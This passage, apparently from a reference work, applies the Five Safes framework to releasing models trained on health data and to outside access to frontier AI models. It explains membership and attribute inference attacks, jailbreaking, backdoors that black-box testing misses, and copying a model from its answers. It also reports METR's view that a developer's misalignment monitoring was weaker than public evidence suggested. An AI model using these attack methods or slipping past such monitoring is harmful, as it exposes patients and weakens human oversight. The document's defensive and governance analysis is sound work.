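The first part works during training. A researcher uses a modified version of a familiar tool, such as the one for random forests, and gets a warning if her settings are likely to produce a disclosive model. By default, the standard version lets a leaf contain a single patient, much like a table cell with a count of one. The TRE can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers cannot edit. The modified version also detects if someone trains a model with risky settings and then changes them to safe ones without retraining.

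The second part runs attacks on the finished model. The likelihood ratio attack trains many similar models to estimate what prediction errors to expect when a given record is in the training data and when it is not. It then checks which pattern the real model's error on that record fits better. Another attack uses the model's outputs for records already labelled as inside or outside the training data, which an outsider would not normally have. This is meant to give a worst-case estimate, since nobody can know what attacks people will invent after the release.

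A third attack tries to infer one value in a person's record, such as whether a patient smokes, by testing every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. A useful model of lung disease should allow some correct guesses about anybody, because smoking affects the lungs. SACRO-ML therefore counts a leak only if the attack succeeds more often for people in the training data than for people outside it.

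When the researcher asks to release the model, the software writes a report for the output checker with the settings, any warnings and the results of the attacks. The checker then decides whether to release the model.

Smith and colleagues describe the package but do not measure how well it works. The nearest evidence is *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, a study of the underlying approach by two of its developers, Preen and Smith (2025). They trained decision trees and related models on several datasets with many combinations of settings. For each combination, they split the data at random ten times, ran the likelihood ratio attack with 100 imitation models, and averaged the results. Settings that were relatively risky on one dataset were also relatively risky on the others, so simple rules could identify most of the riskiest combinations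 before any training. More accurate models were not systematically riskier. This suggests that researchers can often avoid the riskiest settings without giving up accuracy.

Preen and Smith also tested checks on the finished models that need little computation, adapted from the rules for tables and regressions. These checks look at whether there are many more records than parameters, how many people share the same prediction, and whether the model is ever completely certain, which is similar to a table containing a zero. Models that the checks marked as vulnerable usually proved vulnerable to the attack too, but the checks missed some vulnerable models. A TRE can therefore use them to reject some models without attacking them, but not to show that a model is safe. The study covers only tree-based models, so it is weak evidence about neural networks.

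### Handing over the model or only its answers

If a model fails these tests, the TRE can ask the researcher to retrain it, or it can restrict what leaves.

| Option | Control that remains | Main risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | Licence terms | Anyone can copy it and attack it indefinitely |
| Give it to a named recipient | A contract | The recipient may attack it or pass it on |
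| Build it into software or a medical device | Limits on queries within the software | A skilled user may get round the limits |
| Host it and answer queries | The host can screen users, log and limit queries, and close the service | Answers can still reveal who was in the data |
| Keep it in the TRE | All the TRE's usual controls | Doctors can't use it, and outsiders can't easily test it |

The main advantage of a query service is that the host can respond to trouble. DARE UK suggests, for example, accepting queries only from NHS Scotland's computers and watching for long runs of similar queries, which may be an attack. The researcher may also keep a more accurate model, because training no longer has to provide all the protection. But an attacker needs only a model's answers for membership inference, and Brännvall and colleagues point out that closing a service does not retract answers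 already given. DARE UK wants outside testers to try to defeat the query limits, and advises caution because its team had not studied such limits in detail.

Once a model has left the TRE, it may be unclear who is responsible for it. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*, observe that a model may be put to new uses and combined with new datasets that make people identifiable, long after the TRE and the original custodian have stopped being involved. They suggest repeating the ethical review before and after release. A query service has a host who can be held responsible for it, but the host has to decide who may send queries, for what purpose and through what system. These decisions correspond to safe people, safe projects and safe settings in the Five Safes.

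UK LLC, a British TRE that links long-running population studies to other records, lets researchers ask to bring AI models in but, for now, does not let them take models out, under its policy of December 2025. The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee is more permissive in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. Its staff may run membership inference tests and assess how likely a model is to contain individual data, since they can't expect definite proof either way, and they can refuse to release it. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, offers TREs a framework that runs from a project's design to the model's release and says who is responsible at each phase.

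European TREs will soon need procedures for releasing models. The Industry Commons Foundation's *White Paper on Advancing Trusted Research Environments for Healthcare AI* notes that the European Health Data Space Regulation requires all secondary use of health data, including research, to take place in secure environments, but that existing environments have few tools for releasing models.

### Language models

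Large language models make the checker's task harder. Jefferson and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered training examples from GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it could memorise sensitive text even without overfitting. A TRE that checked only for overfitting would miss this memorisation.

Much of the guidance also fits language models poorly. People seldom train one from scratch inside a TRE. They are more likely to adapt an existing model to text such as hospital letters, and GRAIMATTER explicitly excluded such models from its scope. The rule that records should outnumber parameters is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. The attacks in SACRO-ML test predictions about structured records, whereas a language model might repeat a sentence from a patient's letter. Keeping adapted models inside the TRE, as UK LLC does, is reasonable while TREs lack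 good tests for them.

A model brought into a research environment may already contain somebody else's data. HIC checks incoming files for viruses and also wants evidence that any data in the model are allowed to be there, such as an existing agreement or a formal statement that the model contains no individual records.

### AI tools that handle the data

Researchers may also want an AI tool to process the data for them, for instance by sorting thousands of written survey answers into occupations. The Australian Computer Society asked whether the framework needs another "safe" because of AI systems in general. Green and Ritchie report a debate over whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs, and they welcome the debate because it makes everyone say what they think AI is. They accept that autonomous systems might one day need their own dimension.

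Green and Ritchie think the existing five safes are enough for trained models, and cite GRAIMATTER in support. New ethical problems go under projects, training under people, and technical checks under outputs. This seems right for models that leave a TRE, and GRAIMATTER's recommendations fit these categories fairly easily. But GRAIMATTER is not much of an independent test, since its team started by assuming that TREs already used the Five Safes, and one of its members had invented them. It also did not cover tools that read and act on the data.

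Brock Webb takes up such tools in *The Controls That Let You Work* (2026), a chapter of an online book that addresses the US federal statistical system. He keeps the five safes and asks new questions under each. The first question under projects is whether the task needs AI at all. He would let staff use a public chatbot without review to try out survey questions, but would require proper controls for a system that classifies 50,000 confidential records. Under people, he wants security staff to learn how language models work, because those who don't understand a risk will say no.

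Webb's example for settings is a researcher who ran a language model on a local computer so that no data would leave the building. The job failed when the network went down, because the software had been fetching a component from a remote site. The researcher had neither asked for this nor known about it. No data leaked, but the researcher had wrongly believed the setup was offline. Webb advises testing that a supposedly offline system works without a network connection.

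When a user sends a prompt to an outside service, all the text in it goes to the company that runs the model. Webb compares this to giving records to a researcher who has not signed a confidentiality agreement. He would first remove names and addresses, then send only the field that needs classifying. Results then go through the usual output checks, since a small count is just as revealing when a model produced it. Generated text needs an extra check because a model may repeat something from its training data or invent a detail that happens to fit a real person.

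Webb's chapter makes a good case against putting AI under any single safe, though it consists of questions and does not test the controls. A model on the TRE's own machines is part of the setting. If the model belongs to an outside company, that company receives the data, and the custodian has to decide whether to trust it as it would a researcher. A model adapted to the records becomes an output if someone wants to take it out of the TRE. Webb still gives the origin of models its own heading, because who trained a model, and on what data, affects several safes at once.

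Agents, AI systems that choose for themselves which tools to use, are harder to fit into the framework, and Webb covers them only in an appendix. An agent that decides which records to open is doing work a custodian normally trusts to a trained researcher, but it has no career or funding to lose if it breaks the rules. The custodian can limit what the agent can access, which falls under safe settings, and can hold a named researcher responsible for what it does.

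## Applying the five questions to access to AI models

Like a data custodian, a company that has built a powerful AI model has to decide how outsiders may use or study it, and some forms of access are riskier than others. When a TRE releases a model trained on patients' records, the worry is about the patients, but here it is about the model itself. A thief could take its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and then run and alter it. A user could use it to break into computers or design a pathogen. Confidential details of how the company built it could also leak.

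### Who has proposed this

Published proposals to organise access to models around the Five Safes are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest is one sentence in *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues on what people need before they can use a released AI system. They write that some data are unfit for public release, often for legal or security reasons, and give the Five Safes as an example of a framework for managing research access to data. The sentence doesn't extend the framework to models, for which they use their own categories, such as the cost of running a model and the skill it takes.

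Applying the five questions to models therefore means comparing the questions with schemes that others developed separately. Most of these schemes derive from structured access, the idea of letting people use or study a model through controlled interfaces instead of giving them the model. Shevlane (2022) set out the idea in *Structured access*, and Krueger (2022) summarized it in *Structured access to AI capabilities* as developers limiting how others use, reproduce and modify their systems. The usual tool is an application programming interface (API), through which a user's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and gets answers back. OpenSAFELY similarly lets people study health records through a controlled interface instead of giving them the records.

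In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined the needs of outside researchers. They distinguished between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and modifying it. They found it unclear which of these would help researchers most.

### How much of the model to open up

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for external evaluators, meaning people or organisations outside the developer that test its models. At the first level, black-box access, evaluators can question the model, including versions without safety training, and read its answers. At the second, grey-box access, they can also fine-tune the model and see the probability it assigned to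 each word it produced. The third, white-box access, gives them access to all the model's internal calculations.

The levels also set how much information and time evaluators get. At the first level, for example, evaluators learn which safety measures the developer uses, while those at the third see full reports of its internal tests. All three levels allow at least 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most.

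Depth of access matters more here than it usually does with data. Removing too much detail from a dataset prevents some research, but giving evaluators too little access to a model may lead the developer to wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe and release it. Evaluators who can only ask the model questions cannot try every possible input, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. But deeper access also reveals more about the model. An evaluator may be able to work out its size and parts of its design from the word probabilities alone.

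Charnock and colleagues mostly propose tightening the setting. Evaluators can run some white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises with accounts that expire automatically. This is similar to Desai and colleagues' advice to decide the data's level of detail last. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the second level. White-box access is less tested. When they wrote in January 2026, no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private.

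*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts these three levels and examines what could go wrong at each. The report comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on 39 experts. Google supported the work. Its central matrix sets eight kinds of access against risks such as theft of the model, tampering and stolen passwords, with most combinations rated low, medium or high.

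Permission to change a model's internals gets the most high ratings. But even permission only to ask the model questions is rated high for jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, and medium for theft. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them, so the danger comes from combining the answers, as with the epidemiologist's two tables. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

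Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They argue elsewhere in the report that restricted access weakens evaluations, but their matrix has no column for the risk that an evaluator misses something as a result. A developer who relied only on the matrix would always find a reason to give less access.

### Who gets in, and for what

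Neither scheme gives much guidance on which applicants deserve access. This is the main subject of *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The report covers AI tools that make predictions or designs in biology and sorts them into four levels of risk.

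| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or gene sequences, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
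| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

Checks become stricter with each level. At level 2, the provider might confirm an email address and an affiliation. At level 3 it might hold a video call and look for publications, and at level 4 it might read grant documents and ask a colleague at the applicant's institution about the project. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those that DNA synthesis companies use on their customers.

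The scheme explicitly trades controls on settings against checks on people. A provider that keeps the model behind an API can apply the user checks of the next level down, because it can monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw access. This is the simplest form of the graphic equaliser, and it has the same weakness, because nobody has measured whether an API makes up for exactly one level of vetting. Carter and Butchello relied on interviews and a workshop, and they say many methods for monitoring such tools are underdeveloped.

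Checks on people can also exclude those who should have access. Measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions, and several interviewees wanted flexible criteria so that scientists in poorer countries would not be disadvantaged. Checks on people also achieve little without a secure setting. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 without restricting what they could do with the files. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

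None of the three groups presents its scheme as an application of the Five Safes. Sorted under the five questions, they look like this.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | Carter and Butchello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Assume a test for dangerous capabilities | Limit access to what the evaluation needs | Ask for a reason or a specific project at higher levels |
| People | Suggest screening, but no criteria | Vetting, security training | Main subject: identity, affiliation, standing as a scientist |
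| Settings | Discussed as safeguards, outside the levels | Main subject, with risks: secure hardware, logs, expiring accounts | Full copy or API |
| Model | Main subject: depth of access | Eight kinds of access | Four levels of risk |
| Outputs | Confidentiality agreements | Report dangerous findings to the developer | Screen requests and flag unusual use |

The projects row has little in it because only Carter and Butchello propose examining what a particular applicant wants to do. They would check whether the project is legitimate and needs the tool, but not whether it is worth the risk. Outputs get the least attention. All three schemes address how dangerous information might escape, but none has an independent person decide what a user or evaluator may publish.

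### Four ways to give access

The next table, an illustration made for this reference, rates how much control each of four arrangements has on the five dimensions. The model and the depth of access to it replace "data".

| Arrangement | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None, or licence terms | None | None: users' own machines | None | None: the whole model |
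| Public interface | Low: rules of use | Low: an account | High: developer's servers, monitoring | Some: automatic filters | High: answers only, with safeguards |
| Selected organisations (Project Glasswing) | High: securing software | High: developer chooses them | Some: developer can end access | Some: agreed terms | Some: answers only, but from a model with unusual hacking ability |
| White-box access for an external evaluator | High: agreed evaluation | High: vetting, confidentiality agreement | High: secure site or controlled interface | High: review before publication | Minimal: all internals open to study |

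In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic had restricted the model because of a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The table assumes that these organisations use the model through an interface on agreed terms.

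The last row resembles the secure facility for data. The first row is unlike open data because anonymisation protects an open file, and developers have no good equivalent for models. They can train one to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The closest substitute is to release a weaker model. EvolutionaryScale offers its biological model ESM3 through an API and has openly released only a smaller version. This is like removing detail from a dataset, and it limits research in the same way. Some open models are also hard to use because they are expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least $200,000 worth of processors. But small models can run on a personal computer, so developers can't rely on expense to limit access.

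Anthropic's next release shows how controls can move from one dimension to another. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. It stopped choosing its users and instead limited what they could get from the model. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

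### Misuse is a wider harm than disclosure

The comparison between data and models is strongest for settings. It is weaker for outputs, because disclosure is a narrow harm that a checker can often recognise. A table cell with a count of three may identify someone, whoever reads it, whereas a description of a software flaw helps the software's owner repair it and also helps a criminal break in. The organisations in Project Glasswing want these descriptions, so a filter that blocked them would defeat the programme's purpose, and the developer has to rely on having chosen the right people.

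"Safe projects" also means much less when a model can do almost anything. The epidemiologist applied to the TRE with one question about one disease, but a chatbot subscriber may ask for help with a recipe and then with a computer virus. Nobody could review each request as a project. Reviewing projects is more practical for specialised biological tools, or for an evaluation with an agreed scope.

Evaluators pose a distinct problem because their job is to make the model misbehave. The RUSI matrix lists jailbreaking as a risk, but an evaluator who tests a model's safeguards has to attempt it. By contrast, a TRE can forbid an epidemiologist to identify patients because the research never requires it. Hurel and colleagues would handle the problem through agreements on how evaluators report their findings and legal protection for good-faith research.

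A model's risk can also change after the assessment. Better surrounding software can make the model considerably more capable without changing its weights. Culnane and colleagues' criticism of one-off assessments of data therefore applies to models too. A rating needs a date and a reason to revisit it, but the five questions don't cover either.

### When the custodian is the subject

Most research at a statistical office is about patients, firms or workers, so the office only occasionally has to judge a project that might criticise it. An evaluation of an AI model is always about the developer's product. If the developer approves the projects, chooses the people and checks the outputs, it can control criticism of itself while applying all five questions.

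*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The contracts are usually specific to each case, and the public rarely sees the terms. A developer that can limit an assessment's scope may avoid an unwelcome finding by keeping the evaluator from examining the question.

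Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict outputs, since a full report might explain how to get round a safeguard or reveal a trade secret. But readers of the public version of a risk report then have to guess what the missing parts contained, and those parts may be the evidence that matters most. When a TRE blanks a cell in a table, by contrast, readers can see the gap, and it usually concerns a handful of people.

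METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

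The case doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding criticism, since the company let METR see the examples and METR was able to publish its unfavourable conclusion about them. In May, METR (2026) had already published its view that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support a conclusion of very low risk from AI that automates research and development. However, outsiders cannot check METR's reading of the withheld examples. They have to trust METR, which depends on developers for access.

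METR has tried to help readers judge how much redactions matter. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and discussed the cuts Anthropic made for the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. With such a statement, the developer keeps its secrets and readers learn the main thing they need to know about the missing material, which is whether it would change the result.

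### An independent intermediary

One way to address the conflict of interest is to have a third party manage access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme of structured access for researchers. The five questions offer a way to divide the work between such an intermediary and the developer. The developer would keep the weights and run the secure setting, because it knows the system and would suffer most if the weights were stolen. The intermediary would approve projects and researchers and decide what they may publish. The developer could ask the intermediary to remove a dangerous detail or correct a factual error, but could not veto a conclusion.

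The intermediary would play a role similar to that of a research ethics committee in medicine. The intermediary could also help researchers whom a developer might otherwise ignore. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer who selects outsiders by priority areas of expertise may miss unforeseen contributions.

An intermediary needs money and trust, and both are hard to secure. Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected an independent platform for biological tools to be expensive to set up and maintain. Some also thought scientists abroad might find it difficult to take part if an American government body ran it. If developers pay the intermediary, part of the conflict of interest returns. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a nonprofit body that could withdraw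 an auditor's accreditation.

Governments could pay for an intermediary or act as one, but they have interests of their own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an American executive order under which the government can preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The preview is nominally voluntary, and the threshold for which models qualify is classified. Researchers denied access under such a system could not tell whether they were excluded for security or political reasons.

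An intermediary also needs some power over the developer, which could otherwise refuse to take part or offer only shallow access. The European code of practice gives it a little of this power, because signatories commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. The intermediary would also have to see the withheld material, as METR did, so that it knows what the redactions hide before approving them.
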